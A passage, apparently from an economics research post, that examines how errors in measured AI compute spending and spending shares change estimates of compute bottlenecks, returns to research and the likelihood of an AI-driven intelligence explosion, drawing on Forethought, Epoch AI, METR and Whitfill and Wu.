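| −0.15 | 450 | 102 | 30 | 15 |
| −0.2 | 98 | 32 | 13 | 7.6 |
| −0.4 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| −1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The ceiling also depends on λ, the returns to parallel effort. Forethought applies the function directly to the pace of progress, which in effect sets λ to one. Its calculation of the initial speed-up uses a λ of 0.6, and with that value a ceiling of 32 on research effort would be a ceiling of only 8 on the pace of progress.

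### What companies spend

Published accounts suggest a compute share above 0.5. Epoch AI has compiled spending on research compute and on staff for three companies. The shares and ceilings here follow from its figures, with ρ at −0.2:

| Company and period | Research compute, $ millions | Staff, $ millions | Compute share | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,900 | 0.59 | 15 |
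| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 48 | 0.75 | 4.3 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 72 | 0.72 | 5.3 |

Anthropic's compute figure comes from a press report of its training spending, which Epoch AI treats as all of its research compute. For OpenAI in 2024, Ho and Whitfill started from $1 billion of research compute and $700 million of salaries, which gives a compute share of 0.59. They then counted only research staff, added their stock compensation and used a broader definition of research spending, which together raised the share to about 0.75. The two shares give ceilings of 14 and 4, respectively.

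These compute shares could be too low, because the staff costs in the table cover all employees, including those who do no research. If half of Anthropic's staff costs were for research, its compute share would be 0.74 and the ceiling 4.5. The shares could also be too high, because some research compute runs AI agents that write code, and that spending should count as labor. If a company spends twice as much on research compute as on researchers, and a fifth of that compute runs such agents, the share that goes to experiments is 0.53 instead of 0.67, and the ceiling is 23 instead of 7.6.

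*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) calculates spending shares from elasticities instead of the reverse, so it doesn't rely on dollar figures. Using 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021, it estimates how much each team's improvement on earlier models depended on its compute and on its researchers' skill. With both vision tasks pooled, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more skill with 0.28% to 0.30%. Across all versions of the estimate, the elasticities imply that a company minimizing its costs would spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on compute.

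A constant error in the operations that Besiroglu and colleagues counted would not have changed these results. Their range gives ceilings between about 60 and 490 at ρ = −0.2. But single published models are a poor guide to a company that runs thousands of experiments. The σ estimated from the same data is also close to one, and a σ of one would mean no ceiling.

The interviews for *AI 2027* provide another estimate that doesn't use spending data. In them, the estimated slowdown from having a tenth of the compute is 40%, which implies that the pace of progress has an elasticity to compute of ln 0.6/ln 0.1, or 0.22. This elasticity equals λ times compute's share, so if λ is 0.5, the share is 0.44. The direct evidence therefore points to a lower share than the accounts do, and the gap is about as large as the one that doubling compute spending would produce.

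### The pace before the ceiling

Forethought considers ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely. It argues that the exact value within this range makes little difference until AI labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude, so compute bottlenecks probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages. The normalized function gives the following pace, relative to today's, when compute stays fixed:

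| Growth in labor | ρ = 0, share 0.5 | ρ = 0, share 0.67 | ρ = −0.2, share 0.5 | ρ = −0.2, share 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 10 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 46 | 20 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 32 | 7.6 |

With ten times the labor, the choice of ρ hardly matters, as Forethought argues, but with 1,000 times the labor it makes a threefold difference to the pace. An error in the spending share matters at smaller increases in labor. With 100 times the labor, doubling measured compute spending lowers the pace from 10 to 4.6, while moving ρ from 0 to −0.2 lowers it only to 6. The two changes have about the same effect at 1,000 times the labor, and beyond that ρ matters more.

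### Returns to research with fixed compute

Ho and Whitfill used spending shares to judge whether progress would accelerate. They assumed the Cobb-Douglas form, which has no ceiling and in which γ is the spending share. With compute fixed, the condition for acceleration is then

(1−γ) λ/β > 1

They put compute's share of spending at about two thirds, so labor's share is one third and all their estimates of λ/β shrink by a factor of three. The central estimates for language, vision and reinforcement learning fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63, which makes an explosion from software alone look unlikely.

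If compute spending is really half as large, both shares are one half. If it is a third as large, labor's share is 0.6:

| Labor's share | Lowest estimate (λ/β = 1.2) | Language (λ/β = 1.9) | 90% range for language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.36 to 1.07 |
| 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.54 to 1.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 0.64 to 1.93 |

With a share of one half, every central estimate is still below one, but the estimate for language is too close to one to be conclusive. With a threefold error, the language estimate is above one. Here a constant error in compute dollars changes the answer to the yes-or-no question, which a constant error in counted operations could not do.

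Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's inputs is less sensitive. It falls from 0.96 to 0.32 with a labor share of one third. A share of one half gives 0.51, partly because the share also weights the growth of the inputs.

If ρ is negative, labor's elasticity falls as AI labor grows, so this adjustment gets larger. Suppose λ/β is 2.4 and both shares start at one half. Returns then start at 1.2, and progress accelerates until labor's elasticity drops below 1/2.4, or 0.42. At ρ = −0.2, this happens once AI labor has grown 5.4-fold, even though the pace could still rise many times over before reaching its ceiling. At ρ = −0.4, it happens after 2.3-fold growth.

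That second result may explain a claim by researchers at Epoch AI. They cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 in US manufacturing, which corresponds to ρ = −0.4, and concluded that an explosion would end before software had improved tenfold. Forethought could not tell where the tenfold figure came from. If compute's true share were 0.67 instead, returns in this example would start at 0.8, and progress would never accelerate.

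### Whether the formula holds when labor is abundant

Forethought doubts that these estimates of ρ apply to an intelligence explosion. Most of them come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. Economists chose the CES function largely because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range.

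Estimates over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks, and the Cobb-Douglas form describes long-run growth well. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because companies can't make good use of a sudden supply of workers at first, but later invent production methods that suit it. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganize research in days or weeks. In principle, they could replace experiments entirely by working through a neural network's arithmetic themselves, though this would be hopelessly impractical.

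The data on other industries also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Researchers can also improve AI in several ways, such as running small experiments, designing experiments better and building software around existing models, and a company needs only one way that doesn't require much compute.

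Forethought also estimates limits on ρ from the ceiling. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, it considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. If compute's share is 0.5, these judgments imply lower limits on ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2, respectively. If the share is 0.67, the limits are −0.18 and −0.12. A modeler who trusts the judgment about the ceiling would therefore refit ρ after correcting an error in compute spending. The ceiling would stay the same, but the pace at a given amount of labor would change. With a ceiling of 30 and 1,000 times the labor, the pace is 10 times today's if the share is 0.5 and 5.7 times if it is 0.67. Forethought acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

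The most important argument about the share is that more efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, it also doubles research effort. Labor's share then drops out of the condition for acceleration, which is again λ > β. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language would return to 1.9, and errors in the spending share would not affect it.

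Those who expect bottlenecks reply that an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If each experiment takes 1% of a company's chips, the company can run only 100 at a time, however good its software is. Forethought answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. It adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, which has reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run.

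The statistical evidence doesn't settle whether labor can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu find that the two are substitutes if experiments of any size count, but strong complements, with σ near zero, if researchers need frontier-scale experiments. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks, meaning that effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

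At either of Whitfill and Wu's extremes, an error in the spending share hardly affects the ceiling. If labor and compute are substitutes, the pace has no ceiling. If σ is 0.1 (ρ = −9), the ceiling is 1.08 times today's pace with a share of 0.5 and 1.05 times with a share of 0.67. The error changes the ceiling most when ρ is slightly below zero, the range Forethought considers most likely.

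## Feedback loops in "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" and the innovation-network model

Spending shares also matter in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, although they don't appear in its condition for accelerating progress. Tom Cunningham of METR wrote the paper with eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only to technology that fully automates its own improvement. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of software rises as software gets better, even with human labor and compute fixed.

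Forethought's model addresses that question for a company whose AI does all the research. The condition in Cunningham and colleagues' paper also applies while people and AI still share the research, so one can check it against current data.

### A loop with three elasticities

Better software makes AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better software. Let Q stand for capability, since C already stands for compute. The strength of the loop depends on three numbers:

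- r, the returns to research, which is λ/β as before
- ε_R, the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1%
- ε_Q, the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%

Suppose A rises by 1%. Capability then rises by ε_Q percent, and research effort by ε_R × ε_Q percent. According to the research equation, the speed of progress, dA/dt, changes by λε_Rε_Q + (1−β) percent. If that is more than 1%, speed has risen by more than A has, so the growth rate is higher than before. Rearranging gives the condition

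r × ε_R × ε_Q > 1

In Forethought's simplest case, AI labor equals compute times the software level, so 1% better software means 1% more research effort. Then ε_R × ε_Q equals one, and the condition becomes the familiar r > 1.

### Changing the scale of the capability index

Capability has no natural unit, so Cunningham and colleagues measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The paper defines Q as exp(ECI), so one extra point raises ln Q by one. With this definition, ε_Q is about 6.5 in Epoch AI's data, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2).

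They could just as well have defined Q as exp(ECI/10). Doubling efficiency would still add 4.5 points, but the logarithm of Q would rise only a tenth as much, and ε_Q would be 0.65. A given percentage rise in Q would now correspond to ten times as many points, so ε_R would be ten times larger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the size of each elasticity depends on this choice and that their product doesn't. The table uses their calibration, in which r is one:

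| | Q = exp(ECI) | Q = exp(ECI/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability's response to efficiency, ε_Q | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| Value of ε_R needed for acceleration | 0.154 | 1.54 |
| Value of ε_R estimated from recent progress | 0.087 | 0.87 |
| Estimated strength of the loop | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Dividing every model's ECI score by ten is a bigger change than a constant factor error because it changes both elasticities. Adding 50 points to every score would only multiply Q by a constant and leave both elasticities unchanged. The condition survives because it can be stated without the index. When r is one, progress accelerates if research effort more than doubles each time efficiency doubles.

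A constant error in measured compute also leaves the 6.5 unchanged, because it is the slope of a regression of ECI on the logarithm of training compute. If every model's training compute is recorded as three times its true value, only the intercept changes, falling by 6.5 × ln 3, or 7.1 points. Using the 6.5 for efficiency as well assumes that better software and more compute raise capability in the same way, which fails if efficiency gains depend on scale.

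### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues set r to one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to triple each year. The condition then requires ε_R to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To see whether AI is near that threshold, "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI sped up engineering at all. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, or 0.087 in natural logarithms. Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives the loop strength of 0.56. A strength of one would have required a nearly 12-fold uplift over the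 same 16 points.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It also covers only the tasks people do, and research needs compute as well. If labor's share of research spending is one third, making labor four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.6, and the strength of the loop falls to 0.19. With a labor share of one half, it is 0.28. Because this correction uses labor's share, which depends on compute spending, an error in compute spending affects the result.

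Other weaknesses of the calibration work in the opposite direction. An average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the uplift was only 1.2 after the first eight points, it rose by a factor of 3.3 over the last eight, which makes ε_R 0.150 for the later period, almost at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect this elasticity to be rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

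The choice of r matters even more. The yearly tripling of efficiency is an estimate for pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anson Ho's estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage. With research effort still tripling, r would be ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. A fourfold uplift would then give a loop strength of 1.18 and change the answer to the yes-or-no question, which a constant error in compute could not do.

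Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort also works only while efficiency improves at a steady rate, and it may no longer do so. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company's progress on the ECI since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before. Let a be the rate at which the logarithm of g_A is rising. The research equation gives

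a = λg_R − βg_A

so that g_A/g_R equals r − a/(βg_R) instead of r. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, which makes r 1.25, and the growth rate of software is 110 log points a year and on course to double within a year. Research effort must then be growing by 226 log points a year, and the usual ratio gives 0.49. A modeler would conclude that returns are far below one just when progress is accelerating. Measuring r when growth isn't steady is on Cunningham and colleagues' list of future work.

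A loop strength above one, even if correct, describes only the present. AI may be good at improving some algorithms and poor at improving others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training has two steps that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times more efficient cuts the total compute to 55% of its original level, so A rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold gain brings A to only 1.98 times its starting value, and no improvement in that step alone can double it.

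### The growth of research effort when one input explodes

In Cunningham and colleagues' paper, g_R comes from a spending-weighted average over three inputs: researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI systems as researchers.

The weights hardly matter in this calibration because researchers and experimental compute both roughly triple each year. An outsider whose estimate of compute spending is wrong by a factor of three would still calculate a weighted average growth rate of 110 log points a year.

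That changes when one input grows much faster than the others. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its July announcement of a new model family, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That is 461 log points, or 921 at an annual rate. If experimental compute kept tripling each year, inference compute grew at an annual rate of about 1,030 log points.

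How much this adds to research effort depends on inference's share of research spending, and Cunningham and colleagues had no data on it. OpenAI's figure doesn't supply the share, because it is a ratio between two dates. It also concerns research compute alone, while the share in the formula includes salaries in the total. In the following table, researchers and experimental compute each triple every year, spending on the two grows at the same rate, and the inference compute is additional. (If the company took it from experiments instead, so that research compute as a whole only tripled, research effort would still grow by 110 log points a year.) The last two rows divide the 110 log points of yearly growth in efficiency by the growth in effort:

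| Inference's share of research spending after the six months | Negligible | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of research effort at the end of the period, log points a year | 110 | 119 | 138 |
| Average growth of research effort over the period | 110 | 112 | 116 |
| Returns to research, using growth at the end | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Returns to research, using average growth | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

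The averages are much lower because a share that reaches 3% after growing 100-fold started at 0.03%, so for most of the six months inference was too small a part of spending to affect the total. The extra research effort over the period roughly equals the rise in the share, about 3 log points in six months, or 6 a year.

An outsider who believes that inference takes 1% of spending when it takes 3% will therefore underestimate the latest growth in research effort by 18 log points a year and overestimate r. At a 3% share, the threshold for ε_R rises from 15% to 19% per point. But that comparison is biased against AI because it combines research effort growth in 2026 with efficiency growth estimated in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues kept a yearly tripling for both partly to avoid mixing the two periods.

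OpenAI's announcement gives a second measure of the same trend, internal use of agents counted in tokens, which grew about 22-fold over the six months, or 618 log points a year. If inference compute had grown at that rate, a 3% share would give 125 log points of growth in research effort at the end of the period instead of 138. The measures may differ because newer models use more compute per token, or because the token count covers work outside research. OpenAI warns that neither measures research progress.

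### Inferring AI's contribution from spending

The inference share has a second use in the paper, as a way to estimate ε_R without asking engineers about uplift. Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating effective AI labor as inference compute multiplied by Q^θ, where θ measures how much better models can make up for fewer of them. A 1% rise in capability then adds θ percent to AI labor, and AI labor's elasticity is its share of spending, S. Together these give

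ε_R = θS

Older estimates of how training compute trades off against inference compute put θ between 0.15 and 0.3 when Q is exp(ECI), so one more ECI point is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more AI researchers. This range is rough because it combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

In this formula, the loop strength ε_R is proportional to the share S. If the measured share is three times too high, so is the loop strength, and refitting cannot correct the error because the formula has no free constant to adjust.

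Two days after the date on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, Anthropic published some of the data they had asked for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of the company's research compute between July 13 and July 20. If compute makes up 59% of Anthropic's research spending, as it did in Epoch AI's figures for 2025, then S is about 7%. S would be lower if the 12% includes experiments that AI agents ran as well as the agents' inference.

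With S at 7%, ε_R is between 0.011 and 0.021, and the strength of the loop is between 0.07 and 0.14. The estimate based on reported uplift was 0.56. Part of the gap probably comes from engineers overestimating their uplift. But spending shares equal elasticities only when a company has settled on the best mix of inputs, and a company whose spending on an input grows 100-fold in six months clearly hasn't. If AI labor was worth more than companies were paying for it, its share of spending understates its elasticity.

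The size of an error in S depends on which figures are wrong. If an outsider overestimates all of Anthropic's compute spending threefold but gets salaries right, S rises only from 7% to 10%, because the total rises too. If the outsider overestimates inference alone threefold, S rises to 19%. An outsider could easily make the second error by valuing inference at API prices, as Emberson values agents' work in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Outside customers pay those prices, but a company's own cost of running its models may be much lower. This pricing doesn't distort the doubling time as long as the ratio of price to cost stays the same, but it would distort S.

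Solving the condition for S with r at one and θ at 0.3 shows that inference would have to take 51% of research spending before progress could sustain its own acceleration. With θ at 0.15, it would have to take 103%, which is impossible. A threefold error could therefore change the conclusion about a company that seems to spend 60% of its research budget on inference, but not the conclusion about Anthropic in July 2026.

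### Deflating total spending

Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to measure research effort, which starts from total research spending. Spending grows because companies buy more inputs or because the inputs cost more, so

g_R = g_spending − g_prices

where g_prices is the average growth rate of input prices, weighted by spending shares. Economists call an index of such prices a deflator. Getting its level wrong does no harm, since a deflator that is twice too high in every year has the same growth rate as the correct one. Getting its growth rate wrong makes measured research effort drift away from true research effort.

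Compute for AI research is getting cheaper while researchers are getting more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that "no off-the-shelf deflator fits AI R&D". Suppose research spending triples each year and two thirds of it goes to compute. The price of compute falls by 30 log points a year (so a dollar buys 35% more), while wages rise by 10. The correct deflator then falls by 17 log points a year, and research effort grows by 127. If a modeler instead used consumer prices, which rise by 3 log points a year, they would find that research effort grows by 107. If efficiency triples each year, the modeler would estimate r at 1.03 instead of the correct 0.87.

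Relative to the starting year, the modeler's figure for research effort is 18% too low after one year and 45% too low after three. The error drifts even though every dollar figure is correct.

This method still depends on spending shares, because they are the weights in the deflator. The published accounts are consistent with a compute share anywhere from 59% to 75%. With the same price changes, going from one end of that range to the other changes the calculated growth of research effort by about 6 log points a year, which is less than the effect of choosing the wrong deflator.

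Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. These totals include the compute used to serve customers. If research's share of Anthropic's total had halved over three years, which only the company would know, spending on research compute would have grown by 116 log points a year instead of 139.

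### Loops through revenue and inference efficiency

Compute has been fixed so far, but Cunningham and colleagues also describe economic loops, in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, and revenue pays for more compute and data. These loops add terms to the condition, and every term includes one elasticity with capability as the output and one with capability as the input. Changing the scale of the capability index therefore still doesn't affect the condition.

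The loop through training compute could be strong. Its term is 6.5 times the elasticity of revenue to capability, if spending on compute grows in proportion to revenue. With the core loop at 0.56, an elasticity of 0.07, which corresponds to revenue roughly tripling over 16 ECI points, would bring the total to one. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but part of that growth comes from wider adoption of existing models, and investors rather than customers pay for most of their spending. Building chips and data centers also takes time, so this loop works more slowly than one that runs through software alone.

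Cunningham and colleagues consider the loop through inference efficiency weak because of an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. When people did the work, each further 1% speedup cost about $2,500 in labor. If extra inference soon stops helping, making inference cheaper does little for research.

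### Many sectors at once

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, April 2026) provides the general theory behind these extra loops. It models a network of research sectors in which both research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

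The links between sectors form a matrix M, where M_ij is the percentage by which progress in sector i speeds up when the stock of technology in sector j rises by 1%. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, and growth is explosive if it exceeds one. With a single sector, the eigenvalue is that sector's own elasticity.

With two sectors the condition is simple enough to check by hand. If neither sector can accelerate alone, they accelerate together when

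(1 − M₁₁)(1 − M₂₂) < M₁₂M₂₁

In an invented example, software's effect on its own progress is 0.9, chip technology's effect on its own progress is 0.6, and the effect of each on the other is 0.3. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04, and the right side is 0.09. The dominant eigenvalue is 1.085, so growth is explosive even though either sector would slow down without the other.

Suppose that measured software is three times too high and measured chip technology ten times too high. Each error adds the same constant to the logarithm of a stock and to the logarithm of its speed of progress. Percentage changes stay the same, so no entry of M changes. The errors can differ between stocks, as long as each stock's error factor stays constant over time. In models that add up different uses of compute, unequal errors distort the total.

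Changing the scale of a stock in the way that exp(ECI/10) changes capability does alter the matrix. If we measure software by A² instead of A, software's own entry becomes 0.95 and its effect on chip research becomes 0.15. Both sides of the inequality halve, to 0.02 and 0.045, so the answer is the same, although the dominant eigenvalue falls to 1.05. Whether the eigenvalue exceeds one is the only thing about it that doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

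Adding sectors that help one another can raise the dominant eigenvalue but never lower it. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* reaches a similar conclusion by judgment. It puts the chance of sustaining accelerating progress at about 50% for the software loop alone, 65% for the loop through better chip technology, 80% for the loop through producing more chips, and higher still for all three together.

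### The starting values behind a singularity within six years

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which the equations reach infinity. Predicting when a singularity occurs usually requires more information than predicting whether it occurs, so it matters whether the six-year result depends on absolute quantities.

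If the elasticities are constant, it needs only growth rates. Let g_i be the growth rate of stock i. Taking logarithms of each sector's research equation and differentiating gives

d(ln g_i)/dt = Σ_j M_ij g_j − g_i

The equations no longer contain the stocks, so the matrix and today's growth rates determine all later growth rates and the date when they become infinite. Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to trends in AI progress, which give growth rates.

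In the two-sector example, software starts out growing by 110 log points a year and chip technology by 63. Both growth rates rise by about 8% in the first year and by more in each later year, and they reach infinity after 12.7 years. Tripling either stock in the data does not change that date. Doubling both starting growth rates halves the time, to 6.4 years.

Absolute quantities can still affect the results through the initial speed-up, as they do in Forethought's model. Suppose measured compute implies four times as much AI labor as the human labor it replaces, and λ is 0.5 in both sectors. The growth rates then double, and the singularity is 6.4 years away. If the compute needed per AI researcher is set independently of that measurement, and true compute is a third of the measured figure, the growth rates rise by only 15% and the singularity is 11 years away. A simulation that starts from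 growth rates observed after the speed-up avoids this problem.

An error in measured compute could also enter through the automated share of research. Davidson and colleagues stipulate a share of 5%, so no compute error affects it, but one could affect a share estimated from spending on AI labor. Suppose chip research has a λ of one and a Cobb-Douglas form, so that software's effect on it equals the automated share. With the example's other entries unchanged, an automated share of 5% makes the right side of the condition 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015, which is below 0.04, so growth is not explosive. At 15% the right side is 0.045 and growth is explosive, so a threefold error in the share would reverse the conclusion.

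The entries of M are constant only if the inputs to research combine in the Cobb-Douglas form. When labor and compute are complements, each entry depends on how much of both a company has, so the matrix changes as AI labor becomes abundant. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The required speed depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution.

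## Estimating whether labor can replace compute when errors follow prices

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ from the hiring and compute use of leading AI companies. They published two values, 2.58 and −0.10. Extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of compute if σ is 2.58, but not if it is close to zero. A constant error in measured compute changes neither value. Both can change if the error moves with the price of compute, or if companies shift how they divide compute between experiments and final training runs.

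### Why one is the dividing line

In Whitfill and Wu's model, once AI can fully replace human researchers, research labor grows without limit as software improves, while compute for experiments stays fixed.

If σ is below one, research effort levels off at a cap set by scarce compute, so the growth rate of software becomes proportional to A^(−β) and falls with each improvement unless β is negative. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible because a fixed staff of humans could then cause an explosion without AI. If σ is exactly one, research effort has no cap, but a 1% rise in A raises it by only (1−γ)%. If σ is above one, the compute term becomes negligible next to the labor term, and a 1% rise in A eventually raises research effort by 1%.

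| σ | Research effort when AI labor is abundant | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | Approaches a ceiling | β < 0 |
| One | Grows as A^(1−γ) | (1−γ)λ > β |
| Above one | Grows as A | λ > β |

The condition is the same whether σ is 1.5 or 15, so an error changes the conclusion only if it puts the estimate of σ on the wrong side of 1.

### Two regressions on the same companies

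Whitfill and Wu's regression of compute per employee on the price ratio is

ln(C/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

They fitted it to data through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. They report 27 company-years, although those periods add up to 25.

Their headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database. For training compute, they added up Epoch AI's estimates for all the models a company released in a year, and repeated the previous year's figure if the company released no major model. They counted a third of this as research compute. The price of compute is the hourly rent of the chips each company was probably using, divided by the number of operations such a chip can perform in an hour.

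A second version of the model allows for the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Let T be the compute used for training. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is E = xC/T, where x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run a thousandth of the frontier size is just as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. Each experiment costs pT/x. Putting E in place of C, and this cost in place of p, gives

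ln(C/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T − (1−σ) ln x + constant

so the regression needs one more variable, ln T.

The table gives Whitfill and Wu's results, with standard errors in brackets. These errors come from simulations that account for uncertainty in the data, except in the row for local wages.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All company-years | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
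| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Local wages used to predict w/p | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is well within the margin of error around zero. Tadepalli's model omits experimental compute, though Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that this compute strongly complements labor and could slow progress.

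An example with invented trends shows how one set of figures can support both conclusions. Suppose that each year training compute grows by 170 log points, headcount by 40, and the wage relative to the price of compute by 50. Research compute is a fixed third of training compute, so it also grows by 170. Research compute per employee then grows by 130, and dividing that by the 50-point rise in the relative wage gives a σ of 2.6. The number of near-frontier experiments stays constant because research compute and training compute grow at the same rate, so experiments per employee fall by 40. The cost of an experiment relative to the wage rises by 170 − 50, or 120. Dividing 40 by 120 gives a σ of 0.33.

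In both calculations, the company's spending on compute rises relative to its spending on labor. If compute is measured in FLOPs, it is getting cheaper relative to labor, so the company is substituting the cheaper input for the more expensive one. If it is measured in frontier experiments, compute is getting more expensive relative to labor, and the company evidently can't easily use labor instead.

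### Constants that go into the intercept

Headcounts that include other staff and salaries that leave out part of the pay do no harm if the proportions stay constant, and the algebra shows why. Let f be the share of staff who do research, a the share of pay that comes as salary, k the error in compute and b the error in its price. The regression then uses kC, L/f, aw and bp, and the equation becomes

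ln(kC/(L/f)) = σ ln(aw/(bp)) + constant + ln k + ln f − σ ln a + σ ln b

All four factors affect only the intercept, so the slope is still σ. If half the staff do research, the intercept falls by 0.69. If salaries are 40% of pay, as Whitfill and Wu assume, and σ is 2.58, the intercept rises by 2.36. In the experiments version, the intercept also has a term for x, which is −6.9 when σ is zero and x is 1,000.

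The factors must stay constant over time, and some probably haven't. One reader discussing an earlier version of the study pointed out that AI companies pay their staff mainly in equity, which is worth hundreds of times more than in 2017. If total pay grew 10 log points a year faster than salaries, the price ratio in the example grew by 60 log points a year instead of 50, and σ is 2.2 instead of 2.6.

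### Research compute as a third of training compute

The press report behind the one-third figure put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $1 billion for research compute and $3 billion for training compute. The $1 billion is an amortized cost, meaning that OpenAI spread a larger expense over several years. Epoch AI later examined these figures, assumed the expense was spread over two years, and estimated it at $2 billion. It then combined the research and training categories, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them.

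Final training runs took only about a tenth of the resulting $5 billion, so most of the $3 billion for "training" must have gone to other work, such as trial runs and models that OpenAI never released. Whitfill and Wu took T from Epoch AI's model database, which covers only the final runs, so they applied a ratio based on OpenAI's broad definition of training to a series with a much narrower one.

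With the narrow definition, research compute was several times larger than training compute at all three companies for which Denain and Wu have figures:

| Company | Final runs as a share of research and development compute spending | Other research compute per dollar of final runs | Size relative to the one-third assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | $9.40 | 28 times |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $7.10 | 21 times |
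| MiniMax | 22.6% | $3.40 | 10 times |

These ratios are rough. Leaving out MiniMax's Hailuo video models would lower its final-run share to 12.2%, and the training cost of one of those models could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The ratios are also in dollars, but the regression requires operations. If a dollar of experiments buys half as many operations as a dollar of final training, OpenAI's research compute was 14 times what the one-third assumption implies.

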